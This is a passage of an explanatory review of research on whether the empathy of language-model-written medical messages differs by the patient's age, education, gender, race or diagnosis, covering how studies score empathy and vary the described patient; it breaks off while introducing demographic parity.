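# Does the empathy of AI-written medical messages depend on the patient's age, diagnosis, education or gender?

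## Empathy in medical messages written by language models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model. It may be a single question, or a page of instructions with a patient's age, diagnosis and recent test results. Everything in the prompt can affect the reply, including details that nobody meant to influence it.

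Hospitals and patients now use language models for messages about illness, and readers of these messages need more than facts. Someone who has just learned that they have heart disease wants to know what the tablets do, and probably also wants empathy, some sign that the writer understands what the news means to them. Most research has examined whether models show as much empathy as physicians do. Much less has examined whether that empathy varies with the patient described in the prompt, particularly with their age, diagnosis, education or gender.

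### Where models write to patients

Patient portals are the websites and apps through which people message their care team between visits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of US health systems have one, and that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high. Drafting tools are a response to that volume. The clinician sees the patient's message in their inbox with a model-written reply beneath it, and can send the draft, edit it, or write a new reply.

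Clinicians have ignored most of the drafts. In three live pilots of GPT-4 that Hu and colleagues cover, they used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of them, and the 17.5% rose to about 36% in a follow-up that added nurses. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports the same low use in practice, with clinicians editing nearly every draft before sending it. Editing does not necessarily remove the model's tone. In examples from another trial in the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians rewrote the substance of a draft but kept its pleasantries.

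These tools have still spread quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that in 2025 about 42% used AI to generate portal messages, 34% to write discharge summaries for patients and 32% to run a chatbot that patients could talk to. These figures count any hospital that uses the tool anywhere, so the share of messages written with AI, which is unknown, is surely lower. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, uses an AI assistant to draft notes that explain test results, and reports that patients send 32% fewer follow-up messages when the clinician starts from a draft.

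Language models also draft discharge instructions, the pages a patient takes home from hospital, for clinicians to review. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote instructions for 101 patients from their diagnoses and treatment plans, and junior doctors reviewed and finalised them. The prompt included "basic patient information" and asked for a personalised result, so the writing could vary from patient to patient. Human review serves a safety purpose, since up to 18% of the discharge texts that earlier models produced contained potentially harmful inaccuracies, according to *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*.

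When people consult a chatbot directly, no clinician checks its messages before they read them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 22% said they use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF a few months earlier, 32% of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people worldwide bring it healthcare questions every day.

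Younger and more educated adults are more likely to use chatbots for health, so the people who ask are not representative of all patients. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots this way, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. They also found that 44% of college graduates do, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. Users may mention their age or schooling in passing. Since July 2026, users in the United States have also been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, so the model can draw on facts they never typed (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

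### Affective and cognitive empathy

In *The Biased Oracle*, an ETH Zurich study of how models deliver a diagnosis, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a review that counted 43 definitions of empathy. Like many researchers, they distinguish two broad kinds. Affective empathy means sharing another person's emotional state while knowing that it comes from them. Cognitive empathy means understanding that state accurately, either by working out what the person must be feeling or by taking their perspective.

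Yao and colleagues give "I feel sad for you and am here with you" as an example of affective empathy, in which the speaker claims to share the patient's feeling. In their example of cognitive empathy, "I know you are sad and this is hard for you", the speaker claims only to recognise it. Telling a woman who has just been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease that her fear makes sense, which researchers call validating the feeling, could count as either kind, and studies classify it differently.

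Both definitions describe states of mind, which readers can't observe in a written message. They can see whether a reply names the patient's fear, offers comfort or gets the situation right, but not whether the writer felt anything. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, accordingly call the empathy of AI "purely linguistic". Readers also can't tell whether a tired physician who types "I'm so sorry to hear this" feels sorry. Studies of written replies therefore measure expressed empathy, whether a physician or a model wrote them, and don't settle whether a model could feel anything.

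How empathic a medical message seems depends partly on who the reader believes wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed 1,454 lay people answers to medical questions from an online forum, some by physicians and some by ChatGPT, and told them, sometimes falsely, which of the two had written the answer. On a five-point scale, the same ChatGPT answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had. The physicians' answers showed a similar difference, averaging 2.58 when attributed to a physician and 2.33 when attributed to a chatbot.

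### Models compared with physicians

Ruben and colleagues used answers from the study that started this line of research. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a public medical forum on Reddit, each with a physician's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians who did not know who had written each answer rated its empathy on a five-point scale. They gave one of the top two grades to 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 4.6% of the physicians'.

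Some of that widely noted gap reflects how little time the physicians had. They were answering strangers on a forum, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. When research assistants coded a sample of the same texts for Ruben and colleagues, the largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 out of 3 and ChatGPT 1.11. ChatGPT's answers also contained more validation and reassurance.

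Later work has mostly found the same. The systematic review by Richter and colleagues covers research published up to March 2025 and includes eight studies that measured empathy. The model scored higher in seven, and the reviewers count the difference as statistically significant in five. The size of the difference varies a good deal. In a German study, 64 patients gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 and the physicians' answers 2.70. In an Italian study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis scored ChatGPT 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, which is statistically significant but very small in practice.

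Four of the eight studies reported figures that Richter and colleagues could pool. The pooled advantage for the model was 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If scores follow a bell curve, the average model reply scored higher than roughly 85% of physicians' replies. This estimate is rough, because the four studies' results differed by more than chance would explain.

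The eighth study, by Yan and colleagues, found no difference in empathy between ChatGPT and gastroenterologists answering questions about inflammatory bowel disease, with average scores of 3.98 and 3.95. The model's score is close to that in the German study, while the physicians' score is more than a point higher. This comparison is rough because the raters and questions differed, but it fits the reviewers' suggestion that these specialists wrote warmly enough to leave the model little room to score higher. In excerpts from multi-turn consultations, ChatGPT was rated less empathetic than the physicians.

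In one study from the review by Hu and colleagues, however, seven dermatology physicians and three other readers rated the clinic physicians' original replies to 31 real patient messages as significantly more empathetic than ChatGPT's. Overall, it is fair to say that models' written messages are on average about as empathetic as physicians', and often more so. Nearly all the evidence for this concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

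### What the average leaves out

In these comparisons, a model and a physician answer the same patients, and the researchers average the results over all patients. This design works well for comparing the model with the physician, but averaging removes the differences between patients, so it cannot show whether either is more empathetic to some patients than to others.

The German average of 4.18 would be the same if every patient received a reply rated 4.18, or if half received replies rated 4.68 and the other half replies rated 3.68. In the second case, the lower-rated replies would be a full point behind the others on a five-point scale, but still almost a point above the physicians' average. Patients and clinicians would probably not notice the gap, because each patient sees only one reply, and a clinician who checks drafts one at a time sees acceptable messages to different people about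 different problems. The gap can be detected only by collecting many replies and comparing them across groups of patients.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups of patients, whether or not it is harmful. Tailoring is a difference that serves the patient, such as plainer words for someone who left school early. Unfair bias is a difference that serves some patients worse for no good reason. Measuring a disparity is not enough to tell which of the two it is. Yao and colleagues found that models changed both the difficulty and the warmth of their language with the patient's education, and they describe the first change as adaptation and the second as bias. Both descriptions may be right, but each depends on a view about what patients need.

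A claim that empathy "varies with gender" or "varies with education" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the patient in the prompt or to the person who scores the reply. Richter and colleagues report that female patients in the German study gave slightly higher empathy scores overall, to both physicians and ChatGPT. In the Italian study, better-educated participants were somewhat more critical of ChatGPT's answers. These findings describe the raters and do not show that a model writes more warmly to women or less warmly to graduates. A study could detect either of those effects even if its raters were all of the same gender or had the same level of education.

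Outside experiments, the reader may be someone other than the patient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT users in the United States sent more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else. When a 45-year-old woman asks about her 80-year-old father's dementia, the model may tailor its reply to him, to her, or to some mixture of the two. Experiments usually avoid this complication by having the model address the patient directly. Using a language model to score the messages, as Yao and colleagues did for most of their results, adds another. Such a rater has no age or schooling, but it can still be biased towards one kind of text.

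## How the empathy of a written reply is scored

Researchers score the empathy of a written reply mainly with a sentiment program, a classifier trained on labelled examples, a language model that follows a rubric, or human readers. These methods can give the same text different scores. Suppose a woman writes through her patient portal that she has just learned she has heart disease and can't stop thinking about it. The reply below and its scores are invented, except for the reading grade, which comes from a formula.

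> I am sorry you are going through this. This diagnosis is frightening, and it makes sense that you feel scared. The tablets are effective, and we will check your heart again in June.

### Sentiment scores

A sentiment program takes only the reply as input and returns two numbers. Polarity runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and subjectivity from 0 (objective) to 1 (subjective). Studies of medical messages often use TextBlob, a free software library that works from a word list. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* explains that the list scores many English adjectives and adverbs. An intensifying adverb multiplies a word's score by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and a negation reverses its polarity. TextBlob skips words that aren't on its list and averages the scores of the rest, according to *Refining the prediction of user satisfaction on chat-based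 AI applications*.

If the list gives "sorry" a polarity of −0.5, "frightening" −0.6, "scared" −0.5 and "effective" 0.6, the reply to the woman with heart disease averages −0.25. If the clinician deletes the first two sentences, the reply loses all its empathy, but its polarity rises to 0.6 because "effective" is the only scored word left. Polarity measures how pleasant the words are, and empathy with a frightened person often requires unpleasant ones.

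Polarity is somewhat related to empathy in practice. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians reviewed GPT-4's drafts and staff members' replies to real portal messages, without knowing which was which. Replies that the physicians marked as empathetic averaged 0.26 for polarity and 0.56 for subjectivity, against 0.15 and 0.40 for the others. But the standard deviations were around 0.2, so many replies that weren't marked as empathetic scored higher than many that were.

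This weakness matters most when a study finds no difference. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) asked four models for discharge instructions for patients with HIV, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. Polarity and subjectivity scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are proxies for bias and may miss some of it. A model could replace comfort with cheerful advice for one group without changing either score much, so the result is only weak evidence that the instructions were equally empathetic.

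### Readability

Many of the same studies also report how hard a text is to read, usually with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a text at grade 8 should suit a reader in the eighth year of school. The invented reply has 33 words, 3 sentences and 44 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 1.33 − 15.59, or about 4.4.

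The readability formula doesn't measure what the words mean. "You have heart disease. Take one tablet each day. Come back in June." scores −0.3, below any school grade, but offers the patient no comfort. Researchers have good reason to report readability alongside empathy, since patients can't take comfort from a sentence they can't follow. But a reply that is harder to read can also be more empathetic. In the data from Small and colleagues, GPT-4's drafts were harder to read than the staff's replies (grade 8.1 against 6.5). Yet when physicians said why a draft was usable, they cited its empathy for 37% of GPT-4's drafts and 16.5% of the staff's.

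### Trained classifiers and EPITOME

A classifier is a program that learns to label new texts from examples that people have already labelled. The best-known scheme for empathy is EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed for online peer support. The classifier takes both the message from the person seeking help and the response. It scores the response on three components, each 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong):

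- Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong because it names the feeling.
- Interpretations show an understanding of what the person feels or has experienced. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- Explorations ask about things the person has not said. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

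The reply about heart disease would probably score 2 for emotional reactions, since "sorry" names a feeling, and 2 for interpretations, since it identifies her fear. It would score 0 for explorations because it contains no questions for her.

To train the classifier, Sharma and colleagues hired eight freelancers, coached them by phone and had them label 10,143 pairs of messages from TalkLife, a peer support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. On the TalkLife messages, the classifier matched the human labels about 80% of the time for emotional reactions and 87% for the other two components. Most responses contained no exploration, so a program that always answered 0 for that component would have been right about 73% of the time, which makes the classifier's accuracy less impressive. Only 6% of all the examples contained strong emotional reactions, so the classifier had few to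 learn from.

Medical messages differ from peer support in ways that affect the score. EPITOME gives 0 to a response that contains only facts or advice, which is reasonable on a support forum, but a discharge letter is mainly meant to give facts and advice. EPITOME also counts "I also have anxiety attacks" as a strong interpretation, but a chatbot could not truthfully write that. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that models doing this kind of task tend to ignore what the first speaker wrote. If so, a kind sentence would get the same score whether or not it fits the patient, which is a serious flaw in any study that compares patients.

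### One name for different things

Sharma and colleagues class emotional reactions as the emotional side of empathy, and interpretations and explorations as the cognitive side. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, used EPITOME to test whether models respond differently to users of different ages, genders and cultures, and counted all three components as cognitive empathy. They used "affective" for a separate task, in which the model had to predict the emotion in a user's story after any words that revealed it were hidden. That task is closer to what is usually called cognitive empathy, so the paper nearly reverses the two labels.

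| What the study scores | Sharma and colleagues | Malik and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I feel really sad for you" | Emotional | Cognitive | Affective |
| "This must be terrifying" | Cognitive | Cognitive | Cognitive |
| Predicting the user's hidden emotion | Not scored | Affective | Not scored |

Even a single study can classify validation in two ways. Yao and colleagues include it in cognitive empathy when they define their terms, but they instruct their model judges to reward it under affective empathy.

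For this reason, results with the same name can't simply be averaged. Malik and colleagues report that cognitive empathy changed with the user's described identity, while in the ETH Zurich study it hardly differed between groups of patients. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a change in warmth alone would count as cognitive in one study and affective in the other. Only the questions or rubrics themselves can be safely compared.

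### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores a text against written instructions. It normally takes the rubric, the reply, and either the patient's message or the original prompt, and returns a number, often with a short reason. Yao and colleagues, for example, asked for a whole number from 1 to 3 and one sentence of justification. The method is popular because it is cheap enough to use on thousands of replies and because researchers can change what it measures by rewriting the rubric.

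The score depends heavily on how the rubric is worded. If the rubric gives full marks for sharing and validating the patient's feelings, a judge could reasonably give the heart disease reply a 3 for affective empathy, because the writer is sorry and says that the fear makes sense. A 2 would be just as reasonable, because the writer never claims to feel anything like the patient's fear. Some judges also favour text they wrote themselves.

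Another approach is to show the judge two replies and ask which is more empathetic. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, did this with messages from 163 exchanges between physicians and patients who had had prostate cancer surgery. They let the judge declare a tie, which an earlier version of the method did not allow. They then compared its choices with those of three men who had had the same operation. The alignment score was 0.57 with one judge and 0.55 with another, compared with 0.23 reported for the earlier version. The improvement is large, but there were only three raters and the earlier figure came from a different study.

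Pairwise comparison shows which reply the judges preferred but not by how much. They preferred the model's text to the physician's in over 90% of pairs, but the typical margin could have been slight or enormous. Luo and colleagues also didn't define empathy for the judges, so it is hard to know what the judges and the patients were agreeing about.

### Human raters and how far they agree

Human readers usually answer one or more questions about a reply on a scale from 1 to 5. These questions differ, even among studies that all say they measure empathy. In the German study of 64 patients mentioned earlier, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) asked how "empathetic or friendly" each answer was, so a cheerful answer that showed no understanding could score well. Readers may also score the same reply differently. One might give the heart disease reply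 a 5, and another a 3 because it asks the patient nothing about herself.

Even professionals often disagree in this way. In a study by Small and colleagues, physicians who rated the same reply scored 0.09 for agreement on its communication style, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The most thorough comparison of raters is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). It uses 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support, taken from four datasets: Empathetic Dialogues, the Reddit part of EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. Each dataset has its own questions, 21 in all, on scales of three, five or seven points. Three communication experts, crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) and three language models answered them. The researchers measured agreement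 with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question | Experts with each other | Experts with the model | Experts with the crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
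| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Lend an Ear: dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

(The paper's discussion gives the crowd's median as 0.20, but the 21 values in its results have a median of 0.33.)

The model came about as close to the experts as they came to each other. Its 0.60 does not mean that it was better than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the middle rating of the three experts, which is less erratic than any one expert's rating and so easier to match. One exception was whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, on which the model agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance would produce.

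Experts agreed most when the sign of empathy was visible in the text. They agreed well on explorations because anyone can see whether a reply contains a question, but whether it shows understanding is much more a matter of opinion. Crowd workers gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, compared with 20% for the experts.

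Agreement with experts may still be the wrong target for a model judge. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, crowd workers' ratings agreed with theirs at a median of 0.33, and experts' ratings at 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may have been inflating their scores out of politeness. Even so, a model judge's agreement with experts doesn't show that it can predict how a patient will feel.

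### What lay readers miss

Lay readers have trouble distinguishing some kinds of support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 to generate almost 9,000 replies to Reddit posts and separated three kinds of support: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of who or what is to blame. If a patient is angry that his doctor missed a tumour, "It's understandable that you're angry" soothes him, while "You're right, your doctor let you down" endorses his account of events the writer knows nothing about.

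The researchers then asked 94 US adults to look for these behaviours in a sample of the replies. Two clinically trained raters had both identified 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of lay readers caught 18 of them, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). For soothing, a majority caught 86% of the instances. The model endorsed more and reframed less when Chi and colleagues told it to act as a close friend than when they told it to act as a therapist. But lay readers found the two versions about equally helpful, rating the friend version 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist version 2.78.

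The trained raters also had trouble judging endorsement, with a weighted kappa of only 0.40. Still, the result suggests that replies to two groups of patients could get the same average rating from lay readers while offering quite different kinds of support.

### The rater's own age, education and gender

Scores also depend on who gives them. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) asked 189 German patients to rate answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. Women gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 4.1 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers 3.1, a gap of 1.0 point. Men gave them 3.9 and 3.3, a gap of 0.6. The differences between women's and men's scores are statistically significant for both sets of answers, but only about 24 of the raters were men.

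Education had a less consistent effect in that study. Average empathy scores for the physicians' answers fell from 3.4 among patients with a lower secondary qualification to 2.8 among those qualified to enter college, then rose to 3.3 among university graduates. GPT-4o's answers scored between 3.9 and 4.2 in every group. The physicians' highest average score, 4.3, came from the three patients with no formal qualification.

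In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) found a clearer association with education. They showed 224 people in Germany a physiotherapist's answer and ChatGPT's answer to one question from a health forum. Each step up in education multiplied the odds of rating ChatGPT's answer as the more empathetic by 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.70). Each extra year of age multiplied the odds by 0.97, which lowers them by about a quarter over ten years. The rater's sex made no significant difference.

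These odds ratios need some caution because about 86% of participants found ChatGPT's answer more empathetic, so the estimates depend on the 32 who did not. Everyone saw the physiotherapist's answer first, and it had about 55 words, compared with 290 for ChatGPT's. Better-educated readers may have been responding to the extra detail. The Italian study of people with multiple sclerosis found the opposite pattern, so there is no general rule that educated readers prefer a model's tone.

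Findings on the rater's gender and age are similarly mixed. In the study by Armbruster and colleagues, women gave ChatGPT a score of 4.46 and men 4.14, while age had almost no correlation with the scores. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) found no effect of gender among 116 US adults who rated replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder, though raters over 60 gave some small models slightly higher scores. Non-white raters gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 3.81 and white raters 3.53. Non-white raters also scored other models higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only about a third of the raters were non-white. The researchers also screened participants partly by whether their ratings matched a language model's, which could have removed some real disagreement.

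Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points between raters are small, but a study of how models treat different patients may need to detect differences of the same size. If women rated the replies to women and men rated the replies to men, the study could report a gender gap even if every reply were identical. The same raters should score the replies to every group, or researchers should assign raters to replies at random.

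### Coarse scales and ceiling effects

A scale with few points hides small differences. If two replies deserve 1.6 and 2.4 on a three-point scale, a careful rater will give both a 2. Averaging the scores of many replies recovers some of the lost detail, but only when the difference is large enough to change some of those scores.

Yao and colleagues chose three points because raters find it hard to tell neighbouring levels apart on a longer scale. This concern is reasonable, but longer scales are not always less reliable. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, experts' average agreement was 0.46 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 0.60 on the seven-point scale of Perceived Empathy. The questions also differed, so the extra points may not explain the higher agreement. Judging from these figures, a clear question seems to matter at least as much as a short scale.

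A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top of the scale that they hide real differences. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average of 2.8 means that between 80% and 90% of replies received the maximum. A reply that deserves more than 3 still gets 3, so one group of patients can receive adequate replies and another excellent ones, yet both have the same average. Cognitive empathy in the ETH Zurich study averaged between 2.8 and 3.0 for every group, which is consistent with equal treatment but also with differences that the scale could not measure.

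Researchers can reduce the problem by adding levels at the top of the scale or by asking raters to compare replies in pairs, since raters can prefer one reply even when both would score 3. Even then, two warm replies are hard to rank. Luo and colleagues had two judges compare replies that Mistral, a small open model, wrote from scratch with physicians' replies that it edited. One judge preferred the edited replies in 54% of pairs and the replies written from scratch in 7%. The other preferred the replies written from scratch in 75%.

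## How studies vary the patient, and how the method shapes the result

To test whether a model is warmer to some patients than to others, researchers can invent patients and control every detail, or collect real messages and sort them by who seems to have written them. Inventing patients makes it easier to tell what caused a difference, while real messages are closer to what models receive in practice. The two methods can give different results. In one study of GPT-4, changing the described patient barely affected the empathy of its replies, but the empathy of its replies to real messages differed by the writer's apparent race.

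### Swapping one label

In a counterfactual swap, researchers send the same prompt again with only one patient attribute changed. If a man with heart disease gets a warmer reply than a woman whose prompt is otherwise identical, his illness and his question can't explain the difference.

Hanna and colleagues used this design for their discharge instructions. They took 100 real hospital encounters of patients with HIV, each reduced to a table of demographic details, the main diagnosis and how well the HIV was controlled. They sent each table to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B four times, each time with a different race or ethnicity for the patient (African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White). The request mentioned race only as an entry in the table.

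The differences in sentiment were far from significant, with p-values from 0.34 to 0.82 for polarity and from 0.57 to 0.99 for subjectivity, where researchers usually look for less than 0.05. Hanna and colleagues warn that 100 encounters may be too few to reveal a subtle difference. Their statistical tests probably made such a difference even harder to detect, because they treated the four sets of instructions for each encounter as if they were for unrelated patients. Instructions for pneumonia differ from instructions for a broken leg whatever the patient's race, and that variation can hide a small effect. Comparing each text only with the other three for the same encounter would have removed that variation.

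### The average effect of a label

Malik and colleagues summarise the effect of stating a user's age, gender or culture as an average:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)]

Here s is the situation the user describes and a is an attribute, such as "female". Y(s, a) is the score of the reply when the prompt includes that attribute, and Y(s, ∅) is the score when the prompt gives no attribute. E is the average over all situations. If replies average 1.5 with no attribute and 1.3 when the prompt adds that the user is over 55, the average effect of that attribute is −0.2.

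The disparity between women and men is the difference between two effects of this kind, τ(female) − τ(male). The unlabelled replies cancel out, leaving E[Y(s, female) − Y(s, male)], which is an ordinary swap. If "male" and "female" each lower the score by 0.2, the model responds to being told the user's gender but treats men and women alike, so there is an effect but no disparity. This distinction matters for GPT-4o mini, whose replies to Malik and colleagues' users scored lower with almost any label than with none.

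### Several attributes at once

Because real patients have an age, a gender and an education all at once, Malik and colleagues combined traits in their personas. They used six age bands, four genders and eight cultural regions, any of which could be left out, giving 7 × 5 × 9 = 315 personas. They paired each persona with 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences from an older survey and tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The accounts describe everyday events, not illness, so the results may not carry over to medical messages.

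To measure the effect of one attribute within a full persona, they used a second average:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a, others) − Y(s, others)]

"Others" stands for the persona's other attributes, and the average now covers combinations of those attributes as well as the situations. The two averages can differ considerably, as in these results for Llama 3 70B. The first two rows use EPITOME's scale from 0 to 2. The last two show how much anger the model attributed to the user.

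| Measure and label | Label alone | Label within a full persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explorations, user aged 55 or over | −0.667 | −0.003 |
| Emotional reactions, average over cultures | 0.252 | 0.032 |
| Anger attributed to the user, male | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Anger attributed to the user, female | 0.007 | −0.006 |

Adding only the label "55+" to the prompt lowered the explorations score by two-thirds of a point, a large effect on a two-point scale. When the prompt also described the user's gender and culture, adding the age made almost no difference. The first personal detail may change the style of the reply, with later details adding little. If so, studies that use a single label will overstate its effect on replies to a patient whose record contains dozens of facts.

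Malik and colleagues also emphasise that some effects reverse, as in the two rows on anger. These reversals are much less convincing than the shrinkage because all four numbers are within 0.01 of zero and could easily change sign by chance. The reversals also concern the model's reading of the user's emotion, so they do not show that men or women received warmer replies.

Some effects may be small only because the model made little use of the persona. When Malik and colleagues asked the models to recall who the user was, DeepSeek-V3's descriptions had an average similarity to the original of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o mini's.

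Combining patient attributes in every possible way prevents confounding, in which two attributes vary together and their effects can't be separated. If every 80-year-old in a study had dementia and every 20-year-old had asthma, a warmer tone towards the older patients could be a response to their age or their illness.

### Stated labels and indirect cues

All the swaps so far use explicit labels, but patients rarely introduce themselves as "a Hispanic White male". A model is more likely to infer a patient's group from implicit cues, such as a name, a dialect or something the patient mentioned earlier. Researchers often assume that every cue for a group has the same effect.

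*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. The health prompts described symptoms, asked whether to seek care, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Other prompts asked for salary or legal advice. The researchers signalled the user's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female) through a stated label, a first name or an earlier conversation. They also used dialect to signal race. They tested two small open models and GPT-5.2.

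For each prompt, the researchers measured how much a cue about the user's race changed the answer, compared with giving no cue. They then checked whether different cues changed the answers to the same prompts in the same direction. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. When the race was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was about 0.66. So the models answered a Black user identified by name more like a White user identified by name than like a Black user identified by dialect. The cue also affected the size of the gap between Black and White users and, in GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the gap.

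Tonneau and colleagues' results are a good reason not to generalise from a single cue, although the study did not measure tone or vary age, education or diagnosis. Stating that the patient left school at 16 may have a different effect from filling the message with spelling mistakes. The spelling mistakes also change the wording of the question, so the patient's apparent education is no longer the only difference between the versions.

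The names a study gives its patients can make its results misleading. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of pain treatment, gave each group two names. Google's Gemma 3 rated White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Most of that gap came from one name, Greg Baker, whose pain the model rated lower than anyone else's. Todd Walsh, the other White man, scored about the same as everyone else. Had the researchers used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model underrated White men's pain.

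### Rewritten posts and real posts

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) used both invented and real differences between patients. The researchers collected 12,513 posts from 26 Reddit forums, most of them about mental health, and tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two clinical psychologists first rated replies to 50 of the posts without being told which came from GPT-4 and which from other Reddit users. For emotional reactions, they gave GPT-4 averages of 0.86 and 1.11 out of 2 and the Reddit users 0.23 and 0.50. GPT-4's replies were therefore warmer on average, and the researchers then tested whether they were equally warm for everyone.

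For the swap, the researchers chose 11 posts from which GPT-4 could not guess anything about the writer. They rewrote each post to suggest a Black or White man or woman, either explicitly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or implicitly ("Being a 32yo girls girl wearing my natural hair"). GPT-4 and crowd workers answered every version, and the researchers asked the crowd workers to respond as if to a friend. An EPITOME classifier then scored the replies on three components, and the table shows the average of the three.

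| Writer suggested by the post | GPT-4, implicit | GPT-4, explicit | Crowd workers, implicit | Crowd workers, explicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black woman | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Black man | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| White woman | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| White man | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

GPT-4's scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.55, close to the 0.53 for its replies to the original posts. The crowd workers' scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Gabriel and colleagues note that GPT-4 showed less emotional reaction to Black writers than to White ones, but the difference is tiny: averaging the four results for each race gives about 1.34 for Black writers and 1.36 for White writers. With only 11 original posts, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least for these posts.

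The researchers then turned to real posts and sorted them by the race that GPT-4 inferred from the text. This gave 253 posts by apparently Black writers, 58 by Asian writers, 47 by White writers and 520 by writers of unknown race. Their test of fairness was demographic parity:

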